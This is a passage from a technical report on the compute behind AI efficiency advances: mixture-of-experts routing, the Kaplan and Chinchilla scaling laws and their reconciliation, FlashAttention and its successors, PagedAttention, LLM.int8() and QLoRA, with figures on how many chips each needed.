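Later that year DeepSeek found a way to balance the load without a balancing loss, which can pull the router away from the best experts. Its method adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every batch, the training program lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the router picks but not the weights on their outputs. Barnett estimates that this work used 2.76 × 10^21 FLOP, about three weeks on five H100s. DeepSeek used both methods in DeepSeek-V3, along with other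 savings in memory and communication.

By 2025, most of the largest openly released models were mixtures of experts. Meta trained Llama 3 as a dense model but switched to a mixture of experts for Llama 4. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 also use the method. Gundlach and colleagues assume it throughout their projection of leading models' efficiency to 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about the design of their best models, so outsiders can't say exactly what share of leading models use the method in 2026.

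### Why estimates of the gain range from 2 to 7

Sanderson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain at about 7, based on the Switch Transformer's lead over T5-Base. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at 2 or less after comparing several later studies. They did not test the method themselves, because routing and balancing are hard to get right in very small models.

Most of the disagreement comes from which dense model is used for comparison. Doubling T5-Base's training from 250,000 to 500,000 steps lowered its loss by only 0.043. Training a larger dense model would have been a better use of that compute. T5-Large, which does about 3.5 times as much computation per token, reached a loss 0.15 lower than T5-Base's final result in half as many steps. Fedus and colleagues reported a speed-up of 2.5 over T5-Large, compared with 7 over T5-Base. In another comparison, T5-Large took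 131 hours to reach a set loss and the fastest Switch model took 63, a speed-up of about 2.

The figure of 7 is therefore too high for a developer who can choose the size of the dense model. DeepSeek's results also suggest a lower figure. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute. This implies a gain of 2.5, though the two models were trained on different data. OLMoE's developers reported a larger gain, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that those developers did not compare models at equal compute.

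The gain also depends on the task. A partly trained Switch model with 395 billion parameters beat T5-XXL on factual questions, scoring 47.5 against 42.9 on TriviaQA. But it scored lower on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with 87.5 against 89.3. The extra parameters seem to have helped the model store facts more than they helped it reason.

It is less clear whether the gain grows with scale. Sanderson and colleagues call the method compute-dependent and expect its greatest benefits above 10^23 FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant. Krajewski and colleagues found that the advantage over dense models widens with model size and training compute. In the 2017 experiments, the best mixture-of-experts model's perplexity was 30% below the dense model's after training on 10 billion words and 39% below it after 100 billion. But Fedus and colleagues found a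 benefit with as few as two experts, so small models can gain something too. The evidence best supports about a twofold gain at moderate scale that probably rises somewhat in larger runs.

### Which steps needed many chips

The table gives rough figures for the main experiments. Hardware capacity is the chips' peak speed, taken as 4.29 TFLOP/s for a K40 and about 60 TFLOP/s for a TPU v3 core.

| Experiment | Chips | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) | Compute (FLOP) |
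|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest 2017 language model | 16 K40 GPUs | 69 | 6 × 10^17 |
| Largest 2017 language model | 128 K40 GPUs | 550 | about 10^19 |
| GShard, 600 billion parameters | 2,048 TPU v3 cores | 123,000 | about 10^22 |
| Switch models compared with T5-Large | 32 TPU v3 cores | 1,900 | about 10^20 each |
| DeepSeekMoE, all reported runs | not stated | not stated | 1.19 × 10^23 |
| Loss-free balancing, all reported runs | not stated | not stated | 2.76 × 10^21 |

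The 2017 discovery took little computation. The least compute-intensive model needed 240 GPU-hours, about a third of what the Montréal group had used for its five attention models on similar chips. All the experiments that Shazeer and colleagues reported would have used less than 10^21 FLOP even if every GPU had run at its theoretical maximum. A university with 16 GPUs could have made the central finding if it had the engineering skill to divide a model among them, which few academic groups had at the time.

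Google needed so many GPUs mainly for their memory. Each K40 has 12 gigabytes, which let Shazeer and colleagues fit about a billion parameters on it. They trained their 17-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs with 384 gigabytes in total, slightly less than the 400 gigabytes on five H100s. It reached a perplexity of 29.7, and quadrupling the parameters lowered that only to 28.9. A cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s would therefore have allowed nearly all of the 2017 improvement. It would also have allowed the main Switch comparisons, but not GShard's 128-core model, which needed about 7,700 TFLOP/s, or any of the larger models.

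DeepSeekMoE would have taken five H100s about two and a half years, so a small laboratory could have tried the design but not confirmed it at the scale DeepSeek did. A cap on total operations would make mixtures of experts more attractive because they get more out of each operation, but a cap on hardware would remove part of that advantage by limiting the memory available to hold the experts.

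## Compute-optimal scaling laws

In a dense model, unlike a mixture of experts, adding parameters always adds computation for every token. Doubling the model's size therefore halves the amount of text it can train on with a fixed amount of compute. A model that is too small can't absorb much of what is in its data, and one that is too large uses up the compute before it has learned much. A compute-optimal scaling law is a formula for how the model size that gives the lowest loss changes as compute grows.

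OpenAI published an influential compute-optimal scaling law in 2020. DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, published a very different one in 2022, after experiments that used about 2,600 times as much compute as the experiments for the transformer.

### OpenAI's answer

These laws are power laws, in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, found that errors followed power laws in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT published a method for predicting a network's error at larger scales. Researchers already knew that larger networks did better, but as *Scaling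 Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) points out, they had no formula for how much better.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out such formulas for transformers, mostly at OpenAI. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. If C is compute, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of tokens, they concluded that

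N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. Developers scaled their models accordingly. For example, Microsoft and Nvidia's later model, Megatron-Turing NLG, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on slightly fewer tokens, 270 billion.

### DeepMind's three estimates

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent for N in three ways:

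1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss, and they fitted a line through the results. The exponent was 0.50.
2. They fixed nine levels of compute, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against model size, the loss at each level forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size. The exponent was 0.49.
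3. They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs and calculated the best size from it. The exponent was 0.46.

All three are close to one half, so parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times.

The formula in the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. By the usual approximation, C = 6ND, so D is C/(6N) and the formula becomes

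L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens would. Solving for N and D gives the best split:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are exactly one half.

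The constants DeepMind published contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 re-analysis by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, puts them at E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, these constants give a model of about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 20.

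### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind had already used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The three methods gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that amount of compute, so Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount to train Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
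| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, after five examples) | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It has a quarter of the parameters, so running it takes about a quarter as much compute.

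Some of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher had other causes. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a better method of adjusting parameters than Gopher's, and stored its parameters more precisely during training. They found that these changes alone improved smaller models. They also trained Chinchilla on more text, which may have included more of the test material, so they gave less weight to the language-modelling tests.

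The loss formula gives a rough estimate of 2 for the compute-equivalent gain from the better split. With Epoch AI's constants, a model with Gopher's ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss, twice what Chinchilla used.

The gain is much smaller at lower scales. At 10^21 FLOP, the optimal size was 4.68 billion parameters under OpenAI's law and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. But the same formula implies that using the larger size wastes only about 10% of the compute. Any estimate of the correction's share of overall progress therefore depends on the scale used.

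### Why DeepMind used so much compute

The two laws diverge as compute grows because their exponents differ. At 10^21 FLOP, their recommended model sizes differ by a factor of 1.6. At Gopher's compute budget, which was 576 times larger, extending each law with its own exponent gives about 480 billion parameters for OpenAI's and 69 billion for DeepMind's, a factor of 7.

Measuring the exponent accurately requires training runs that span a wide range of compute. Suppose the estimated best model size is 1.2 times too high at one end of the range and 1.2 times too low at the other. If the range spans a factor of 10, the exponent will be off by 0.16, which is most of the difference between 0.73 and 0.50. If it spans a factor of 500, as in DeepMind's second method, the error falls to 0.06. But a run at the top of that range uses 500 times as much compute as one at the bottom.

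Barnett estimates the development compute at 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, just inside the large range. This figure cannot include Chinchilla itself, which took more than five times as much compute to train. Five H100s would take a little over two years to run the experiments and about twelve more to train Chinchilla.

DeepMind had another reason to train larger models. The best model size did not rise with compute along a perfectly straight line, and fits to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the data gave different slopes, so extrapolating from very small models would have misled the group about large ones. Most of the models in its analysis had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

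### How cheaper studies traced the error

Hoffmann and colleagues thought OpenAI's main mistake was its learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. OpenAI had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all its models. Partway through a run, the learning rate had hardly fallen, so results taken then understated what a shorter run could achieve with a schedule matched to its length.

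An academic group from Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). They first reproduced OpenAI's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed the procedure one step at a time on two collections of web text.

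| Procedure | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay and tune other training settings for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because OpenAI originally measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. The learning-rate decay, which DeepMind had mainly suspected, made little difference, and three other problems explained the gap.

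- OpenAI left out the output layer, which calculates a score for every word or fragment in the vocabulary. This understated the computation by about 10% in the largest models of the reproduction and 90% in the smallest.
- Warm-up lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens at every size. Small models needed hardly more than that in total, so they had to train on too many tokens to get past it.
- The batches were too large for small models, which got only a few hundred steps of training.

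All three distort the results most for small models, which changes the slope. Because the distortions shrink as models grow, DeepMind's larger runs would have kept them from skewing its results even if nobody there had noticed the cause.

Porian and colleagues used runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP to predict the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget, and their prediction was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Each of their experiments with a fixed schedule used 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, and the search for good settings used another 2.04 × 10^20. Together, the final experiment and the search took about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or three days on five H100s. That is roughly 1/300 of Barnett's figure for DeepMind. By a rough count, the whole study used 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

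Tim Pearce of Microsoft Research and Jinyeop Song of MIT found the largest of these errors mostly by calculation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). They started from DeepMind's loss formula and asked what OpenAI would have measured if it were correct. In their approximation, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in total, while one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. They simulated 20 models in OpenAI's size range and obtained an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used.

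They checked this by training five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Training the five models at each of four learning rates took about 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in minutes. But the experiment did not reveal the warm-up problem, and the simulation needed DeepMind's data as its starting point.

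Epoch AI's re-analysis required no model training. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the size, compute and loss of 240 models from the positions and colours of points in one of DeepMind's graphs. DeepMind's published constants fitted these points badly. They implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20, a ratio that its other two methods supported.

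DeepMind's published error range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously narrow. Epoch AI calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit even worse. Epoch AI's corrected exponent is 0.51, and its optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

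### Whether a small group could have found the law first

Epoch AI and Pearce and Song relied on DeepMind's results, so their work shows only that outsiders could check the law with little compute. The experiments at Tel Aviv and its partner institutions are better evidence of how much compute the discovery needed, because the group trained its own models and used about as much compute as OpenAI did in 2020. OpenAI therefore had enough compute to find the right exponent, but missed it because of how it set up its experiments and counted compute. Eight V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, could have run the decisive experiment and the search for settings in about two weeks at 30% utilisation.

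Porian and colleagues already knew DeepMind's answer, so they could keep looking for mistakes until their exponent matched it. A group working in 2020 would not have known that 0.60 was still too high. Porian and colleagues also tuned their settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had recommended. They acknowledge that this could have favoured DeepMind's law, but their analysis suggests the effect was small. They also started from training methods developed for Meta's Llama models, which did not exist in 2020.

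But a careful group without DeepMind's answer could have noticed that something was wrong with its experiments by checking how well they predicted a larger run. When the settings were well tuned, the lowest loss at each level of compute followed a smooth curve that correctly predicted the larger run's loss. With poor settings, the curve predicted it badly.

A small laboratory could probably have found an exponent near one half by 2020 or 2021, but it would have struggled to convince anyone. Its models would have had under a billion parameters, and its result would have contradicted OpenAI's advice, which had guided the training of GPT-3. A test at 10^21 FLOP would have taken about eight days per model on five H100s, but the efficiency gain at that scale is only about 10%. Chinchilla was much stronger evidence because it beat a model four times its size, and only a few companies could have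 trained it.

A cap of 10^21 FLOP per project would have allowed the experiments that recovered the correct exponent, but not DeepMind's full set of runs or the training of Chinchilla. Not knowing the law would also have done little harm, because nobody could have trained a model large enough for OpenAI's mistake to waste much compute.

### Training past the optimal point

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. This ratio does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which grows with the number of parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models on far more tokens per parameter so that the models take less compute to run.

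Training a smaller model on more tokens can reduce total compute. By Epoch AI's constants, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same predicted loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. But it would use 70 billion fewer operations for each token it processed after training, so it would save compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens, far fewer than a popular model can process.

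The best ratio for training also varies somewhat with the data and the model. DeepSeek found that higher-quality text favours larger models and fewer tokens, while the MiniCPM team found that its small models needed more tokens per parameter than DeepMind's law recommends. Large companies have enough compute to measure the ratio for themselves. Meta did so for Llama 3, in experiments that Barnett estimates used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about two thirds of DeepMind's total.

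### Cheaper ways to fit a scaling law

DeepMind gave each run its own learning-rate schedule, which added compute because it had to train the same model again for every number of tokens. With a constant learning rate, a single run provides measurements at every point along the way. Porian and colleagues found that this cut the compute for an experiment from 2.99 × 10^20 to 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP and still gave the right exponent. Pearce and Song found the same in their tiny models. A constant rate produces worse models, so it suits measurement better than final training.

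Porian and colleagues concluded in hindsight that they could also have found good settings using only models of up to 57 million parameters, which would have reduced the compute for that search from 2.04 × 10^20 to 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP.

Small experiments can predict the loss of very large models if developers use the same methods throughout. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a 10,000th of its compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, each of those models used at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 16 days on five H100s. OpenAI had first built training software designed to behave predictably across scales, and it still had to train GPT-4 to confirm the prediction.

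Recent work has tried to make better predictions from fewer training runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns against training every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, because the resulting formula predicts poorly at other ratios. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of OpenAI's and DeepMind's. When fitted to a subset of the runs in one collection, it had about a sixth of the error of DeepMind's formula on the furthest extrapolations. A variant of the new formula had almost four times the error of the basic version on the same test.

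DeepMind's main conclusion has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it holds even after sizeable changes to the parameter counts used to derive it. Fitting a new scaling law is still error-prone, however. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can substantially change the conclusions, and that researchers often leave out details others would need to repeat the work. It includes a checklist for reporting such studies but identifies no procedure that guarantees a good fit.

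## FlashAttention and other university work on using chips better

In 2022, GPUs running the attention layers of a transformer spent much of their time waiting for data. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), by five researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo, introduced a method that reduces this delay by moving far less data, while giving the same results as ordinary attention. The experiments needed only about eight GPUs, and most large language models now use this method or one derived from it.

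### Why attention was slow

A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. On Nvidia's A100, the chip the group used, the large memory holds 40 or 80 gigabytes and can transfer 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The small memory sits beside the arithmetic units, with 192 kilobytes in each of the chip's 108 processors. It totals about 20 megabytes and transfers around 19 terabytes a second.

The arithmetic is faster still. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second in matrix multiplications, or roughly 300 to 400 in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number from the large memory. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times, which keeps the chip busy. Softmax does only a few operations on each number, so its speed depends on how fast the memory can deliver the numbers.

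Standard attention goes back to the large memory at every stage:

1. The chip reads the queries and keys, calculates the scores and writes them to the large memory.
2. It reads the scores back, applies softmax and writes the resulting weights.
3. It reads the weights and the values, and writes the output.

For N tokens, the scores form a table with N rows and N columns. With 1,024 tokens and queries and keys of 64 numbers each, as in GPT-2, the table has about a million entries, 16 times as many as the matrix of queries. With 8,192 tokens, the table would have 128 times as many entries as the matrix of queries. A table of this size moves between the memories four times.

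Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it, for example by skipping some of the scores. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these methods reduced the number of operations without running any faster, because their inventors had mostly ignored memory traffic.

### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the small memory, a technique called tiling. It carries out all three stages on one block before loading the next, so it never writes the table of scores to the large memory.

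Softmax makes this difficult, because it divides every weight by a sum over the whole row, and the program does not have that sum until it reaches the last block. The solution is a running softmax. For each token, the program keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted total of the values so far (o). When a new block arrives with scores s_j and values v_j, it updates all three:

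m_new = max(m, largest s_j)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m_new)

o_new = e^(m − m_new) × o + Σ e^(s_j − m_new) × v_j

Programs subtract the largest score before taking exponentials because the exponential of a large score can exceed the biggest number the chip can store. If a later block contains a larger score, the earlier sums are too big, so the program multiplies them by e^(m − m_new), where m is the old largest score and m_new is the new one.

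Suppose one token has scores of 2, 1, 4 and 0 for four tokens whose values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each block holds two tokens.

| After | Largest score m | Sum ℓ | Total o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (scores 2 and 1) | 2 | 1 + 0.368 = 1.368 | 10 + 7.36 = 17.36 |
| Block 2 (scores 4 and 0) | 4 | 0.135 × 1.368 + 1.018 = 1.203 | 0.135 × 17.36 + 30.73 = 33.08 |

The output is 33.08 divided by 1.203, or about 27.5. Applying softmax to all four scores at once gives the same answer. These formulas follow the second version of FlashAttention, which divides only once, at the end. The 2022 version divided after every block, with the same result.

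Training also needs the weights in the backward pass, when the program works out how to adjust the parameters. Standard attention stores the whole table of weights until then. FlashAttention stores only the output and the final m and ℓ for each token, and recalculates the weights block by block in the small memory. Recalculating them adds operations but takes less time than fetching the table.

The saving in memory traffic follows from the size of the blocks. If the small memory holds M numbers and each key has d numbers, a block has room for a number of tokens proportional to M/d, so N tokens need a number of blocks proportional to Nd/M. For each block of keys and values, the program goes through all the queries and outputs, which have N × d numbers each. The total traffic therefore grows with

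N²d²/M

compared with Nd + N² for standard attention. On long texts, the ratio between the two is M/d², apart from constant factors. About 100 kilobytes of small memory holds 50,000 16-bit numbers, which gives a ratio of 12 for keys of 64 numbers and 3 for keys of 128. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of small memory. Traffic still grows with the square of the text's length, as the arithmetic does.

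### What it saved

In a test with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium on an A100, FlashAttention performed 13% more operations than standard attention but moved 4.4 gigabytes instead of 40.3. It took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, which is nearly six times as fast. The speed-up for a whole model is smaller because attention is only part of the work. The group measured these training times on eight A100s:

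| Model | Compared with | Time before | Time with FlashAttention | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Nvidia's record-setting code | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |

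Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, offered code that was popular but slow. The 1.7-fold speedup over Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, is therefore the fairer figure for a developer who already had good code. The gain for BERT was smaller partly because its texts had only 512 tokens. In later tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, FlashAttention raised training speed by a third with texts of about 2,000 tokens and by a factor of 2.4 with texts of about 8,000.

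Attention also took up to 20 times less memory, which made longer texts practical. GPT-2 small trained on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM took with 1,024, and its perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5. With 16,000 tokens, a transformer did better than chance for the first time on Path-X, a test of whether a line connects two points in an image. It scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

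Sanderson and colleagues class FlashAttention as an innovation that helps at every scale of compute. That is reasonable, although the benefit depends heavily on text length. The gain is entirely in chip time. Measured in operations, FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain is slightly below 1 at a fixed text length, because it recalculates the attention weights. It would therefore help a developer whose hardware is capped, but not one whose total operations are capped.

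### Why an exact rewrite needs few training runs

Researchers who propose a new model design have to train models to find out whether it is better. FlashAttention calculates the same formula as standard attention, so its inventors could run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Comparing the outputs and measuring the speed each take a fraction of a second on one chip.

Barnett estimates the development compute at 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about five days on five H100s, and the hardware capacity at about 2,540 TFLOP/s, slightly more than eight A100s. Nearly all of that compute went into demonstrating the method's benefit. Training GPT-2 small and medium with FlashAttention took 9.6 days in total, or 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP at 30% utilisation, so Barnett's figure seems to cover those two runs and little else. Including the Hugging Face and Megatron-LM versions of the runs would roughly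 triple the estimate and move the project into the middle range. But the group could have shown that the method was correct and fast without any of these runs.

Other rewrites of this kind also took little computation to develop. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 innovations as mathematically equivalent to the methods they replaced, and eight of those took a negligible number of operations. Most of the eight, including ZeRO, are methods for training across many chips.

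FlashAttention's formula is equivalent to standard attention, but its results can differ on a real chip because it adds numbers in a different order and chips round their results. Dao and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention learned at the same rate as those trained with the other programs. But *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses cases in which training with FlashAttention fails when the chip stores numbers with few digits. Some training runs are therefore still useful for checking even an exact method.

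### What Nvidia and Google had already worked out

The running softmax came from Nvidia. In *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, Milakov and Gimelshein (2018) showed how to compute softmax with three memory accesses per number instead of the usual four, inspired by a 1962 method for calculating variance. On a single V100 GPU, their softmax ran up to 1.3 times as fast, close to the reduction in memory accesses. They also suggested merging softmax with the layer before it to avoid another memory access, but called this more challenging. FlashAttention does this within attention, where softmax follows a matrix multiplication.

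Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google came closer in December 2021. They calculated exact attention block by block without storing the full table, and Barnett estimates that their experiments took only 1.95 × 10^18 FLOP on hardware capable of 123 TFLOP/s. But they were trying to reduce how much memory attention uses rather than the traffic between memories. According to Dao and colleagues, their program ran at about the same speed as standard attention or slightly slower. It also kept a temporary output for every block and combined these outputs at the end, while FlashAttention updates a single output as it goes.

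The Stanford and Buffalo group recognised that memory traffic was the main limit on attention's speed, and put the whole calculation into a single GPU program, or kernel. Database researchers had long designed algorithms around memory traffic, and the group applied the same approach to attention. It started from attention code in Apex, an Nvidia software library. Google and Nvidia had the main ingredients and far more chips, so compute does not explain why a university group developed FlashAttention first.

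### Later versions and the companies that joined

FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40% of an A100's peak speed, while the best matrix multiplication programs reach 80 to 90%. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, roughly doubled its speed. Working at Princeton and Stanford, he made three main changes:

- He removed some of the operations outside matrix multiplication, which take 16 times as long on an A100.
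- He divided long texts among the chip's processors. The first version gave each attention head of each text to one processor, so a single text with 16 heads would occupy only 16 of the 108.
- He changed how groups of threads within a processor share the work, so they no longer have to exchange partial results.

Companies had already begun to contribute. Phil Tillet had written his own version of FlashAttention in Triton, a GPU programming language he began at Harvard and continued at OpenAI. Dao credits him with the idea of dividing long texts among processors. Dao also built on CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, and thanks a developer for adding FlashAttention to PyTorch, widely used deep learning software that began at Facebook.

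Version 2 reached only 35% of peak speed on Nvidia's next chip, the H100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75%. Its authors came from Colfax Research, Meta, Nvidia and Together AI as well as Princeton and Georgia Tech. The H100 multiplies matrices about 250 times as fast as it calculates exponentials. With keys of 128 numbers, attention needs 512 times as many operations for multiplication as for exponentials, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. In version 3, one group of threads calculates the exponentials for softmax while another multiplies. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 TFLOP/s. The program also assigns some threads to moving data and others to calculating, a technique that Barnett traces to academic work in 2014.

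Nvidia's Blackwell chips made the imbalance worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the chips double the speed of matrix multiplication, while exponentials and the small memory improve more slowly. FlashAttention-4, which Ted Zadouri, Dao and four colleagues published in 2026, approximates exponentials with polynomials and skips some corrections to the running softmax.

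Further gains have been small and specialised. The code in Stashuk, Yu and Shah's *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) ran an average of 7.3% faster than version 4 on a B200, a Blackwell chip, but 1.5% slower in one of the four kinds of test. All three work at Meta or Colfax. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search by AI agents, describes such improvements as requiring deep hardware expertise and repeated debugging. They also require access to new chips. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026), which presents a GPU simulator, had no B200 measurements of its own and had to compare its results with the published figures for version 4.

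### Three more university methods

In 2023, Woosuk Kwon and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published PagedAttention, which saves memory when a model is in use. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new one. For OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, this takes about 0.8 megabytes per token. Existing systems reserved enough memory for the longest possible text in each request, and most of it stayed empty. A 40-gigabyte A100 has about 12 gigabytes left after loading the model, which is enough for seven requests if each reserves space for 2,048 tokens, or nearly fifty if each uses 300 tokens and reserves no more. PagedAttention allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, as an operating system does for ordinary programs. Their software, vLLM, served two to four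 times as many requests as the best earlier systems with the same delay. The tests used at most eight A100s and involved no training. vLLM has since become one of the standard programs for running open models, and in 2025 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, which large technology companies support.

Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington reduced the memory that each parameter takes. Their 2022 method, LLM.int8(), stores each group of numbers as 8-bit integers from −127 to 127 with a shared scale. If the largest number in a group is 60, the steps are about 0.47 apart, so anything smaller than 0.24 rounds to zero. They found that unusually large numbers like this become a serious problem in models of about 6.7 billion parameters, but only in a few columns of each matrix. By keeping those columns at 16 bits, they halved the memory a model needs with almost no loss of quality.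 Barnett estimates that the work used 1.39 × 10^21 FLOP on hardware capable of 1,248 TFLOP/s, equal to four A100s, and classes it as industrial because some of the authors worked at Facebook and Hugging Face. In 2023, Dettmers's group released QLoRA, which stores a model at 4 bits and trains only a small set of added parameters. A model with 65 billion parameters then takes up about 33 gigabytes, so the group could adapt it on one 48-gigabyte GPU in a day. That run took at most about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, though the group trained more than a thousand models over the whole project. Both methods became part of Hugging Face's software, and QLoRA is commonly used to adapt large models on a single GPU.

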